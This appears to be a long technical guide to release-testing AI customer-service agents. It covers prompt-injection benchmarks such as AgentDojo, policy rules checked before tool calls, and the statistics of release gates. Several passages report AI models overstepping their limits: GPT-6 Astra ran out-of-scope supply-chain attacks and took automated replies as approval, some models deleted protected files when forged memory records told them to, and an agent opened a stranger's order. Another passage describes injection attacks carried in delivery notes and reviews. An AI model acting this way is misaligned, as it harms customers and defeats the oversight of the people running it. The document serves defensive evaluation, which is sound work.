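| Qwen3.8 Max | 0 of 75 | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 75 | 3 of 25 |

These agents had avoided the counterfeit largely because they had a better option. A case description should therefore list the tools available to the agent, and an agent with only one tool for a job should be tested with only one. Xu and colleagues built the counterfeits themselves and ran 25 trials per release in the single-program test, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Their argument against grading by output alone doesn't depend on those rates.

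They also tried an instruction that a developer might well put in a prompt, telling the agent to compare all the programs before choosing. When the counterfeit came first, this cut the number of times agents ran it from 27 in 60 runs to none. On two kinds of task outside the main study, it made almost no difference, with 25 failures in 60 runs instead of 26.

### AgentDojo as a template

The usual template for testing prompt injection is AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It places an agent in simulated banking, travel, office and workplace-chat environments, and the original version has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's instructions reach the agent through content it reads during the task. A program checks the environment to see whether the agent completed the user's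 task and whether the attacker's goal was met. Running the same tasks without injections gives a baseline for the agent's performance.

The banking part pairs each of 16 tasks with each of nine goals, which makes 144 cases. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *NOMOS* that three kinds of rule cover all nine goals, and that seven of the goals can be judged by whether the user named the target, such as the account receiving a payment. The 144 cases help show whether an attack works in different circumstances, but they test only a few separate permissions.

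Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences. Yu and colleagues tested an undefended open-weight model on its banking tasks, and attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time. But several defences now have reported rates at or near zero, so a low score no longer distinguishes one good defence from another. The standard attacks are also static, and an attacker who adapts to the agent may succeed more often. For the shop, AgentDojo is a good model for the delivery-note case, but its users are always honest, so the team has to write its own cases with a dishonest customer.

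### Turning a written policy into rules

Yu and colleagues also built a system that turns a written policy into rules for a program to check before each tool call. A language model reads the policy and proposes rules, and an ordinary program then tests each rule against the descriptions of the tools. This second step is necessary because the language model can turn a reasonable policy into an unworkable rule. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", it produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. The second step repaired or rejected 36.7% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13.2% for a retailer.

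A rule can pass these checks and still block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues therefore replay the rules over agent runs recorded without them to see which calls the rules would have refused. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task. The replay has the same purpose as a harmless twin, but it tests the rule before it is put into service.

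On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the finished rules cut the share of the agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline agent also made far fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, but it became more reliable, so the drop doesn't suggest over-blocking. Reliability was measured with pass^k, the share of test cases that succeed in all of k repeated runs, and pass^5 rose from 51% to 67% of pass^1.

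On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, but task success with no attack under way fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. With only 16 tasks, that drop could be due to chance, but the policy clearly caused one of the failures. To stop injected payments, it allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or already paid. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, the policy blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the file.

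The same policy also let some injected payments through. In eight of 288 attack runs, the agent sent one to someone the user had paid before. The policy allowed the payment and the attacker's account received nothing, so neither the rules nor the benchmark counted it as a successful attack, even though the user could still lose money. Cases derived from a permission list can't show that a permission is too broad, so someone has to review the list as well.

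Rules in this form can control the agent at run time and also define a violation in the tests. Using the same code for both is risky, because a faulty rule would allow a forbidden call and then mark it as correct. Yu and colleagues count violations against a separate reference version of the policy, but the count still depends on how they read that policy. Under a more lenient reading of the user-confirmation clause, the airline agent's original violation rate was 36.8%, a little over half the headline figure. Yu and colleagues work for the company that built the system, so independent tests would make the results more convincing.

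### Cases with no attacker

An agent can also exceed its permissions without anyone trying to make it. In the shop's sixth case, the order lookup fails, so the agent searches by surname to try to answer the customer and opens a stranger's order. Song requires scenarios for missing data and broken services as well as adversarial ones. Under Song's rules, an agent may not treat a failed lookup as proof that no order exists, or use another tool to get around a denied action.

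In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity work with a defined scope. It counted how often the model attacked software supply chains outside that scope. AISI excluded the scenarios it had used in early testing and ran each of the remaining 90 five times, with a limit of 200 turns per run. It switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse to see the model's full range of behaviour. Most scenarios began partway through a job, with a summary of the work so far, because agents on long jobs replace older parts of the conversation with summaries when they run out of space.

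Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 completed none, but AISI tested it on a smaller set, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes. These rates are for models without their usual filters, so they do not measure how often the released product would do the same. AISI thinks the safeguards would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. It also warns that a model may act differently when it notices signs of a simulation.

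Unclear instructions could explain some of the attacks, so AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It also often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The shop could turn this into another case, in which the agent passes a 70-pound refund request to staff, receives an automatic acknowledgement, and must not treat it as a decision. In the harmless twin, a member of staff approves and issues the refund, and the agent tells the customer.

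OpenAI reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, but adds that Astra had more flags for searching for credentials. These findings are compatible with AISI's because OpenAI sampled its staff's coding work while AISI tested long cybersecurity jobs, and the newer model can be safer in one kind of work but more dangerous in another. A team comparing a candidate with its baseline should therefore draw its test cases without an attacker from the agent's actual job, including times when the permitted route fails.

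Failures of this kind can also stop a release. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation.

### When a tool or permission changes

Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for changing delivery addresses. The team has to add a row to the permission table, write cases for each "no" in that row, and review the old cases. An instruction in a delivery note could now redirect a parcel, but the existing delivery-note case checks only for a new refund, so it would still record a pass if the agent changed the address. The team has to add address changes to that case's forbidden effects and the address log to its evidence.

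Two tools can also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. A tool that reads orders and a tool that sends email might each look safe, but an attacker could use them together to send a customer's order history to a stranger. Iyer and Babu assign a risk level to each tool separately and acknowledge that this misses harm from combinations. When the shop adds a tool, it should therefore consider what the new tool makes possible when combined with each existing one.

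Changing a limit can make an old test wrong. If the shop raises the refund limit to 100 pounds, the 70-pound refund becomes legitimate. A candidate that grants it would fail the old test, which would be a false block. The team should turn that case into a harmless twin and write a new attack above 100 pounds. If the shop instead lowers the limit to 30 pounds, an old check for refunds above 50 pounds would miss a forbidden 45-pound refund and could cause a false pass. Song changes the written rule before the scenarios and gives each rule a permanent identifier so that the team can find every test that refers to it.

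New cases are needed when the agent gains a new source of content, even if its permissions stay the same. Once the agent can read product reviews, anyone who writes a review can put text in front of it, so the team should repeat the relevant attacks with the hostile content in a review.

Delegation is harder to test because the second agent may have its own permissions. Suppose the support agent passes a request about a missing parcel to a claims agent whose software account can read every order and refund up to 200 pounds. In Song's method, an agent that receives a task may do only what both the delegating agent and the original caller are allowed to do. For this request, the claims agent may read only that customer's orders and refund no more than 50 pounds. Software outside the agents works out these limits at each handover, so the support agent cannot grant extra authority by claiming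 to have it. An agent that the system creates during a run starts with no privileges.

In the tests, "who is asking" should still be the original customer, even though the claims agent receives its request from the support agent. Hostile content can also enter through the handover message. If a delivery note claims that staff have approved a refund, the support agent might pass that claim on as a fact. Song separates verified facts from unverified ones in handovers, and a test can check that the claims agent does not act on an unverified approval.

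The evidence also has to cover both agents. If each refunds 40 pounds on the same order, each stays within the 50-pound limit, but the customer receives 80 pounds. The team will catch this only if it links both agents' actions to the original request and adds up the refunds.

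## How many trials a gate needs to tell a regression from chance

Even a well-designed test case can mislead if the agent runs it only once. Suppose that in one run out of a hundred, the support agent obeys the instruction hidden in the delivery note. A gate that runs this case once will pass the agent 99% of the time, and the agent will then serve thousands of customers.

Chance affects the held-out score too. If the 200 tasks are an independent sample of customers' requests, a candidate that would resolve 76% of real requests has about an 11% chance of completing the required 160 tasks, a false pass. A candidate that would resolve 84% has about a 5% chance of completing fewer than 160, a false block.

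Some of this variation comes from which tasks the team happened to draw, and some from the agent, whose answers can differ between runs even with random sampling turned off. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, cite work on reasoning models in which accuracy moved by up to 9% after changes that in theory should have made no difference.

### Every run or any run

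Running each case several times helps, but the team has to decide how to combine the results. Song uses pass^k, the share of cases that succeed in all of k runs. The similar-looking pass@k is the share that succeed in at least one. If a case succeeds with probability p on each independent run, its chance of counting as a success is

pass^k: p^k

pass@k: 1 − (1 − p)^k

With five runs, the two measures are far apart.

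| Success rate per run | Chance that all five succeed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 77% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |

Pass@k shows whether an agent can do a task at all, which is useful if someone will pick the best of several attempts. The shop's customers get one attempt, so pass^k is the better measure for its gate.

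Pass^k also distinguishes between agents that have the same average. Suppose two agents each average 80% on 200 tasks. One completes the same 160 tasks every time and never completes the other 40, so its pass^5 is 80%. The other has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass^5 is only 33%. The first agent is easier to manage because the shop can route the 40 kinds of request it always fails to staff.

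A team that switches from single runs to pass^5 should reconsider its threshold. For 80% of cases to succeed five times in a row, an agent that is equally reliable on all of them needs a success rate of almost 96% per run. Song gives 95% as an example threshold for quality rules, and meeting it with pass^5 would require a success rate of 99% per run.

For safety rules, Song requires a pass^k of 100%, with k between three and five. That is sensible, but an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of its runs on a case will still pass all five runs 95% of the time. If forty cases each have that 1% violation rate, the gate makes 200 runs and catches at least one violation 87% of the time (1 − 0.99^200). Repetition works quite well against a fault that affects many cases, such as a badly weakened prompt. Catching the same fault in a single case with 95% probability would take 299 runs of that case.

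More runs also make it more likely that a grading error will block a good candidate. If the grader wrongly reports a violation once in a thousand runs, 60 attack cases with five runs each will block a flawless candidate about 26% of the time. The team should check a reported violation against the log before rejecting the candidate, and should not simply rerun the case and keep the better result.

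### What no successes in 60 attempts can rule out

The shop's attack threshold is zero successes in 60 attempts, but that result doesn't mean the attack success rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 60 attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 4.9%. Even if one attack in 21 succeeded on average, the agent would still have about a 5% chance of resisting all 60. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

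These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but the shop's 60 attempts are twelve wordings of each of five situations. In the worst case, all twelve wordings of a situation succeed or fail together, so n is effectively five and the bound is 45%. Running each attempt five times would not bring the bound down to 1%, because the extra runs repeat the same attacks. Even a large, varied suite bounds the rate only for attacks like those in it, because real attackers choose their methods instead of drawing them at random.

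### Comparing two versions case by case

A candidate can clear the 80% threshold on held-out tasks and still be worse than the version it would replace. Suppose the shop runs both versions on the same 200 tasks.

| | Candidate completes the task | Candidate fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline completes the task | 160 | 12 |
| Baseline fails the task | 4 | 24 |

The baseline completes 172 tasks and the candidate 164, a net loss of four points. Both clear the threshold of 160.

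McNemar's test (1947) can help the team decide whether this loss is more than chance. It uses only the 16 tasks on which the versions disagree. If the candidate is as good as the baseline, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either version, and the chance that at least 12 of the 16 favour the baseline is 2,517 in 65,536, or 0.038. This is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided p-value also includes results equally lopsided in the candidate's favour, which doubles it to 0.077.

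The test also has two approximate forms. McNemar's original statistic is (12 − 4)² / 16 = 4. Song gives a version with a continuity correction, (8 − 1)² / 16 = 3.06, and recommends the exact test when there are few disagreements.

| Form of the test | p-value | Regression at the usual 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided | 0.038 | Yes |
| Exact, two-sided | 0.077 | No |
| Approximate, original | 0.046 | Yes |
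| Approximate, with correction | 0.080 | No |

The same 200 results can therefore block the candidate or let it through, depending on whether the team uses a one-sided or a two-sided test. A two-sided test makes sense when either system might be better, as in *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a new Yiddish language model with a Llama model. At a release gate, an improvement is no reason to block, so a one-sided test is more appropriate, and Kübler and colleagues choose it for the same reason. The team should write down its choice before it sees the results, because someone who wants the release could otherwise argue for the two-sided test to get the candidate through.

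Pairing the results matters more than the choice of form. If the team treated 172 and 164 as scores from separate sets of tasks, its estimated standard error for the difference would be 3.7 points instead of 2.0, and the one-sided p-value would rise to about 0.14. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a typical compressed model, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. In one of their examples, compressing part of a Llama model's computation lowered its accuracy by 0.79%. Their paired test detected the loss with a p-value of about 0.00002, but a test that treated the two scores as independent did not detect it.

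A large p-value doesn't prove that the candidate is as good as the baseline. Suppose the candidate fails and the baseline succeeds on 6% of all requests, while the reverse happens on 2%. By the approximation in Kübler and colleagues, a one-sided test with 200 tasks has only about a 64% chance of detecting this four-point loss, which is called the test's *power*. Raising the power to 90% would take about 430 tasks.

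Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing examples on which the versions are unlikely to disagree. They report a way to cut MMLU Pro, a large benchmark, by almost half while keeping most of the useful examples. This suits a set used only to compare versions, but the shop also uses its held-out set to estimate how many customers the agent will satisfy, and removing the easy tasks would distort that estimate.

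If the team runs each task several times, it should combine those runs into a single verdict per task, such as whether all five succeeded. Counting them as five separate tasks would exaggerate the evidence. McNemar's test is also unsuitable for the attack suite. Even if a candidate newly failed four attack cases and newly passed none, the one-sided p-value would be 0.0625, so the result would not be statistically significant.

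### Three verdicts instead of two

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay framework deals with weak evidence by adding a third verdict. AgentAssay is the work of a single author, published as a technical report, and several of its numbers need checking, but the verdicts themselves are easy to understand. The framework runs one scenario n times and computes a range of plausible success rates, known as a Wilson interval. If s is the observed success rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

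[s + z²/(2n) ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The verdict depends on where the interval lies:

- Pass, if the lower end is at or above the threshold.
- Fail, if the upper end is below the threshold.
- Inconclusive, if the interval includes the threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to the shop's 200 tasks if they are independent. With a threshold of 80%, a candidate passes if it completes at least 172 tasks and fails if it completes 148 or fewer. Anything from 149 to 171 is inconclusive, including 168, which passes under the shop's simpler rule. The shop would have to either run more tasks or accept that a score of 168 is only moderate evidence of a true rate above 80%.

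AgentAssay uses a different rule to compare a candidate with a baseline. It runs the scenario many times on each version and computes a one-sided p-value. (The runs aren't paired, so Bhardwaj uses Fisher's exact test or a z-test instead of McNemar's.) Let α be the accepted chance of a false alarm, β the accepted chance of missing a regression, and δ the smallest drop that matters. The verdicts are then:

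- Fail, if p < α and the observed drop is at least δ.
- Pass, if p ≥ α and the test had a power of at least 1 − β.
- Inconclusive, in all other cases.

Without the condition on power, a team could pass almost any candidate by running so few trials that no regression could reach statistical significance.

To fail a candidate, the rule also requires an observed drop of at least δ, which Bhardwaj includes so that trivial losses don't block a release. If the true drop is exactly δ, chance will make the observed drop smaller than δ about half the time. The rule would therefore fail such a candidate only about 50% of the time, rather than the at least 90% that Bhardwaj claims when β is 10%. Most of the remaining results would be inconclusive, so this wouldn't usually cause an automatic false pass, but people would have to make far more of the decisions than the claim suggests.

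Bhardwaj also adjusts for testing many scenarios at once. With 50 scenarios, none counts as a failure unless the smallest p-value is 0.001 or less. This prevents false blocks but makes a regression confined to one scenario much harder to detect. A team that cares about every scenario may prefer to accept more false alarms and investigate them.

### Checking the figure of 100 runs

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, with α at 5% and β at 10%. This is about right for comparing a candidate with a fixed standard of 90%, when the team wants to detect a true rate of 80%:

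n = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 101

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and 10% error rates.

A regression test usually compares two measured versions, so the errors of both estimates count:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214

The team needs 214 runs of each version, or 428 in total. With only 100 of each, it has about a 64% chance of detecting the drop. Bhardwaj also gives this second formula but still uses 100 runs as the standard number in the experiments. The formula cited for the figure of 100 gives about 190.

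Bhardwaj estimates that 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex agent costs $5 to $15 per run. Running both versions 214 times per scenario would cost more than four times as much. Some agents cost far less, and runs in AgentAssay's own experiments averaged about three cents each. A team can also reuse stored baseline runs if the test conditions haven't changed. If it has thousands of them, the baseline's rate is almost fixed, and the candidate needs only a little over 100 new runs.

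### Stopping early

Many tests could end sooner, since it takes fewer than 100 runs to see that an agent fails almost every time. But a team can't compute an ordinary p-value after each run and stop when the result looks favorable, because each check is another chance to be misled. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and Bhardwaj adapts for agents, sets its stopping limits to allow for these repeated checks.

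The test keeps a running total that measures how much better a bad success rate explains the results than a good one. If the good rate is 90% and the bad rate 80%, each success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.693, so about six successes cancel one failure. The candidate passes when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), or −2.25, and fails when it rises to ln((1 − β)/α), or 2.89. Starting from zero, it passes after 20 successes in a row or fails after five failures in a row.

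By Bhardwaj's formulas, the test needs about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half the fixed number. Bhardwaj reports 52 runs for 90% and 34 for 80%, but the 34 doesn't follow from the formula. An agent with a true rate of about 85% needs around 80 runs on average, and the test doesn't guarantee which verdict it will get.

In this test, α is the chance of a false block and β is the chance of a false pass. Setting them at 5% and 10% allows a false-pass rate twice the false-block rate. A team more worried about false passes could swap the two values, which would raise the minimum number of runs needed to pass from 20 to 25.

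In AgentAssay's experiments, which covered four models and three kinds of agent, sequential testing used 22 runs instead of 100. However, every run passed, so the test always stopped at its minimum number of runs. The experiments therefore show how quickly it clears an agent that never fails, but not how many runs it saves on an agent near the threshold or how often it catches a regression. Bhardwaj says that tests with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

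Bhardwaj also reports that "behavioral fingerprinting" detected changes with a power of 86% where pass/fail testing had none. A fingerprint describes a run with 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A changed fingerprint can be an early sign that the agent needs checking, but it isn't yet evidence of a regression, because a longer answer, for example, isn't necessarily worse.

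The largest reported saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored runs instead of making new ones. That can't work for a new candidate, which has no stored runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the report that regression tests need new runs of the candidate.

### Rerunning until a pass

A team can also undermine a careful test by rerunning it after a failure. Suppose a bad candidate has a 20% chance of passing a noisy gate. If the developers blame the first failure on bad luck and are willing to run the gate up to five times, the gate is effectively pass@5, and the candidate's chance of getting through rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

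A candidate with a success rate of just over 77% on every task has about this chance of completing 160 of the shop's 200 tasks. If the team instead planned five runs from the start and required 800 successes out of 1,000, the same candidate would pass only about 2% of the time. This takes the same amount of work but counts every result. Reruns are less of a problem when the agent is consistent. If it completes the same 154 tasks every time, it will never reach 160, however many times the team reruns the test.

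A rerun is sometimes justified, for example if the order database crashed during the test. The team should define such faults in advance, repeat the whole affected run and keep both records. If developers change the candidate between attempts, they are also reusing the held-out tasks, which weakens the result further.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies a related problem, in which a manufacturer keeps proposing updates and the chance of a wrong approval grows with each test. One of its policies limits the expected number of bad approvals over a moving period. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and the manufacturer gets that part back when the test drops out of the period. A team could treat resubmissions the same way. If it allows five attempts and limits the chance of a false pass to 1%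 on each, the chance of at least one false pass can't exceed 5%.

### Small losses that add up

Small regressions can also add up to a false pass over many releases, even if the gate measures each one perfectly. Suppose the shop accepts any candidate that is no more than two points worse than the version in use. It starts with an agent that resolves 95% of requests, and each new version is 1.5 points worse than the last. Every release satisfies the rule, but after ten of them the agent resolves only 80%, which still just meets the shop's threshold.

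Researchers who test new drugs call this problem bio-creep. A trial may show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and a later trial may use the new drug as its standard. Feng, Emerson and Simon looked for the same drift in medical software after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers deploy some updates under rules agreed in advance. They simulated software that classifies patients and tracked its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An acceptable update had to be no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

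In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. After 20 approvals, both would be 12.5 points lower. The policy of comparing each update only with the last approved version consistently let the software deteriorate, even though it required an improvement on at least one measure.

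The simplest remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed reference version. In the shop's example, the second release is already three points below the original and breaks the two-point rule. A test on 200 tasks would probably miss a gap that small, but the gap grows with each release and reaches six points by the fourth. If the fourth release and the original disagree on 10% of tasks, McNemar's test has about an 85% chance of detecting the loss.

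But a fixed reference becomes too easy to beat once the product has improved. In another simulation by Feng, Emerson and Simon, the updates got better for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten-round declines and recoveries. The policy that compared every update with the original version did worst, about as badly as approving everything, because a much worse update could still match the original. Comparing each update with the last approved version gave the best average performance in this simulation.

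Two of their policies controlled the drift in the first simulation and also avoided the large swings in the second. Both compare an update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. One also keeps a separate benchmark, which it replaces only when a newer version proves better. In these simulations the patients never changed and new data arrived at every step, so the results may not carry over directly to a shop with 200 tasks and changing customers. The shop can still adopt the benchmark rule, making a release the new reference only after it has beaten the old one.

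The shop must also be able to run the reference model when it replaces the held-out tasks, because a paired comparison needs both models' scores on the same tasks. If the provider is about to retire the reference, the shop should choose a successor while both models still work and run them on the same tasks. It can then record how far the new reference scores below the old one and subtract that gap from the two points it allows.

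## How test results become a decision to release, hold or reject

A test run produces a candidate's score on the held-out tasks, the number of successful attacks and a comparison with the baseline. The team then needs a *decision rule* to turn these results into a decision to release, hold or reject the candidate. The same results can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Totals, floors and zero tolerance

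The simplest rule is a *weighted total*, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the shop weights the shares of tasks completed and attacks resisted equally. A candidate that completes 168 of the 200 tasks and resists all 60 attacks scores 92.0%. One that completes 190 tasks but resists only 59 attacks scores 96.7%, so the shop would prefer it even though it opened a stranger's order in the attack it failed to resist.

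Giving attacks more weight is only a partial fix. The leaky candidate scores 11 points higher than the safer one on tasks and only 1.7 lower on attacks, so attacks would need about 87% of the total weight before the safer candidate scored higher overall. Even then, an agent that completed all 200 tasks and let one attack through would beat the safer candidate.

A *floor* is a minimum score on one dimension. If the shop sets a floor on every dimension, a candidate has to clear them all, and completing more tasks can't make up for missing the floor on attack tests. But each floor applies to an average, so a candidate can clear an attack-test floor set below 100% even if some attacks succeed. Adding floors also makes the shop more likely to block a good candidate. If a good candidate has a 5% chance of missing each of five floors, and the misses are independent, it has a 23% chance of missing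 at least one.

Under *zero tolerance*, the team names a forbidden effect, such as opening another customer's order, and rejects any candidate that causes it even once, whatever its average score. This works for effects that a program can detect reliably and that the shop can't undo. It doesn't suit ordinary tasks, since no agent explains every delay well. The shop combines a floor for ordinary tasks with zero tolerance for forbidden effects, and can still use a total score to choose between candidates that pass both.

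### A better score with three privacy failures

Song uses a constructed example with invented numbers to show how a total can hide harm, and reports having often seen the pattern in practice. In the example, an agent that decides whether to publish customers' product reviews sends too many angry but harmless ones to a person. A developer edits the prompt to stop this. The team then runs 200 cases under pass^5, which counts a case only if all five runs succeed.

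| Cases | Before the edit | After the edit | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews (120) | 114 | 119 | 118 |
| Unclear or outdated policy (40) | 38 | 38 | 39 |
| Reviews the agent should settle itself (20) | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| Reviews containing personal data (20) | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Overall rate given by Song | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |

The edit raises the overall rate from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes three reviews that contain personal data, such as the customer's email address. (The counts after the edit actually add up to 191 of 200, or 95.5%, and those after the repair to 97.5%. Song's argument holds either way, since the correct total rises even more.)

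A minimum pass rate might not catch the privacy failures. The edited agent handles 17 of the 20 privacy cases correctly, or 85%, so it would pass if the minimum were 80%. A minimum of 90% would block the edit, but only if it applied to the privacy cases separately. If they were pooled with the 40 policy cases, the agent would pass with 55 out of 60, or 92%. Song's rule allows no privacy failures, so it blocks the edit before the developer can merge it.

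To make the repair, a program passes the details of the failed cases to a language model, which proposes a line giving the privacy rule priority over the judgement of tone. Song keeps a repaired candidate only if it does at least as well as the current version on every group of cases, does better on at least one, and commits no prohibited action. This avoids having to choose weights for the groups. However, a candidate that is just as good as the current version will often score a case or two lower in some group by chance, and the rule will reject it. The rule is therefore better suited to searching for candidates, when another attempt takes little effort, than to the final decision, for which Song uses a paired statistical test.

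### One prompt that worked every time

Averages can also hide a problem within a single dimension. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested whether forged records in an agent's memory could make it delete files even though its instructions gave it read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. Leong ran 50 attack prompts ten times each on 15 models, and counted a model as resistant if its average rate of delete commands was below 10% and the confidence interval excluded 25%.

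GPT-4o-mini issued the delete command in ten of 500 runs, or 2.0%, so it counted as resistant. All ten came from the same prompt, which worked in all ten of its runs. An attacker who finds that prompt can keep using it. A model that issued the command once in every 50 runs of each prompt would have the same average but would be much harder to exploit. A gate should therefore report the worst case next to the average, and a zero-tolerance rule accounts for the worst case automatically.

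Even this reliable attack depended on the test set-up. When Leong reran the prompts in October 2026, GPT-4o-mini again issued the command in 2.0% of runs with the original arrangement of messages, but never in a different arrangement that ended with a message from the user. The model carried out authorised deletions in both arrangements, so the zero wasn't due to an inability to delete.

In the same study, all 500 of GPT-5.5's original runs failed because the service rejected a setting, and the log recorded each one as a run without a deletion. At a release gate, the untested model would have received a perfect safety score. Leong found the mistake in an audit and reran the model, which issued no delete command in 500 valid runs. Song's rule that an indeterminate run counts as a safety failure would have exposed the error at once.

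How the team defines a violation can matter more than the limit it sets. In another of Leong's experiments, 29 models received forged records that didn't name a folder to delete. Leong had decided in advance to count a deletion only if the command named the protected folder. Many models deleted the folder above it, which didn't count, although on a real computer this would normally destroy the protected folder too.

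| What counts as a violation | Average rate | Models above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The command names the protected folder | 1.2% | 4 of 29 |
| The command targets the protected folder, something inside it or a folder that contains it | 12.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Any delete command | 20.2% | 16 of 29 |

With a 5% limit, a gate would reject 4, 13 or 16 models on the same 14,294 runs, depending on how it defines a violation. Leong chose the middle definition after seeing the data, which calls for some caution, but it comes closest to the harm the agent was supposed to avoid. A team can prevent this problem by defining the violation as the effect, such as the loss of the protected files, before running the test. Leong has withdrawn several headline claims from an earlier version of the paper, including its use of the 1.2% figure alone. The data has not been released, so other researchers can't yet check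 the counts.

### What Maiorano's gate could detect

Maiorano's study of a marketing assistant gives the results of all 38 runs. The gate promoted a build if all five measures met their thresholds. It rejected a build (Maiorano calls this a rollback) if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold. It held all other builds for the engineering team to examine.

| Measure | Needed for promotion | Rejected below | Range in 38 runs |
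|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 56% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept over a conversation | 90% | 63% | 100% in every run |
| Response time that 95% of answers beat | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety pass rate | 95% | 66.5% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers citing a source where needed | 80% | 56% | 50% to 100% |

The gate issued 36 promotions and two rejections, both due to the citation rate. It never issued a hold, so the study provides no evidence about how engineers handle near misses.

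Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed, a method called ablation. All 38 builds would have passed without the citation measure, and they would also have passed a gate that used only task success and response time. Maiorano concludes that the citation measure was the main way to detect severe regressions.

The full gate caught every severe failure in these 38 runs, but the ablation can't show that it always would. Maiorano gives no independent definition of a severe failure, and the two severe builds are the two that the gate rejected, so it could not have missed any. Both rejections came in the first two runs, and the citation rate rose to 100% in the third, so a single fault may explain them. Maiorano also doesn't report how many questions needed a source, so a rate of 50% could mean one answer out of two or 20 out of 40.

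The evidence for the safety measure is weaker still. The safety score was 97% in all nine runs with 59 tests and in all nine with 86 tests. It was 98% in all four runs with 88 tests and 96% in all eight with 106. The score was also constant within each of the other suites, so across more than 20 releases it changed only when the test suite changed. The same few tests may have failed every time because the assistant's input filters never changed. The measure never distinguished one build from another, and removing it from the gate changes none of the 38 decisions.

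The study doesn't show whether the safety check can detect a bad build, because no build had a known safety fault. A team could find out by weakening a filter in a test copy and checking whether the safety score drops. A build is also rejected on safety grounds only if its safety score is very low, so one that failed 30% of its safety tests would be held instead.

Task success had been around 92% to 95% in pilot runs, and Maiorano set the minimum at 80% to allow for normal development. The gate didn't compare each build with the previous one, so a build could lose 12 points and still pass. In 2017, Google's engineers had recommended a tighter limit on how far a build could fall below the previous one.

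The gate's published pseudocode treats longer response times as better, so teams that copy the gate should also check the code. On Maiorano's own results, the pseudocode would promote none of the 38 builds, hold 28 and reject ten, nine of them because they responded too quickly. The real gate promoted 36, so it must have used different code.

The AI judge's low agreement with the gate (kappa 0.13) was measured on 40 cases that the gate had passed and 20 that it had failed. The judge accepted 13 of the 20 failures, mostly answers that were good but slow. The more important result for false passes is that it rejected nine of the 40 passes, for faults such as invented product features, answers that broke off and replies in the wrong language. The two human assessors also agreed poorly with the gate (kappas of 0.17 and zero), but they agreed better with each other (0.36).

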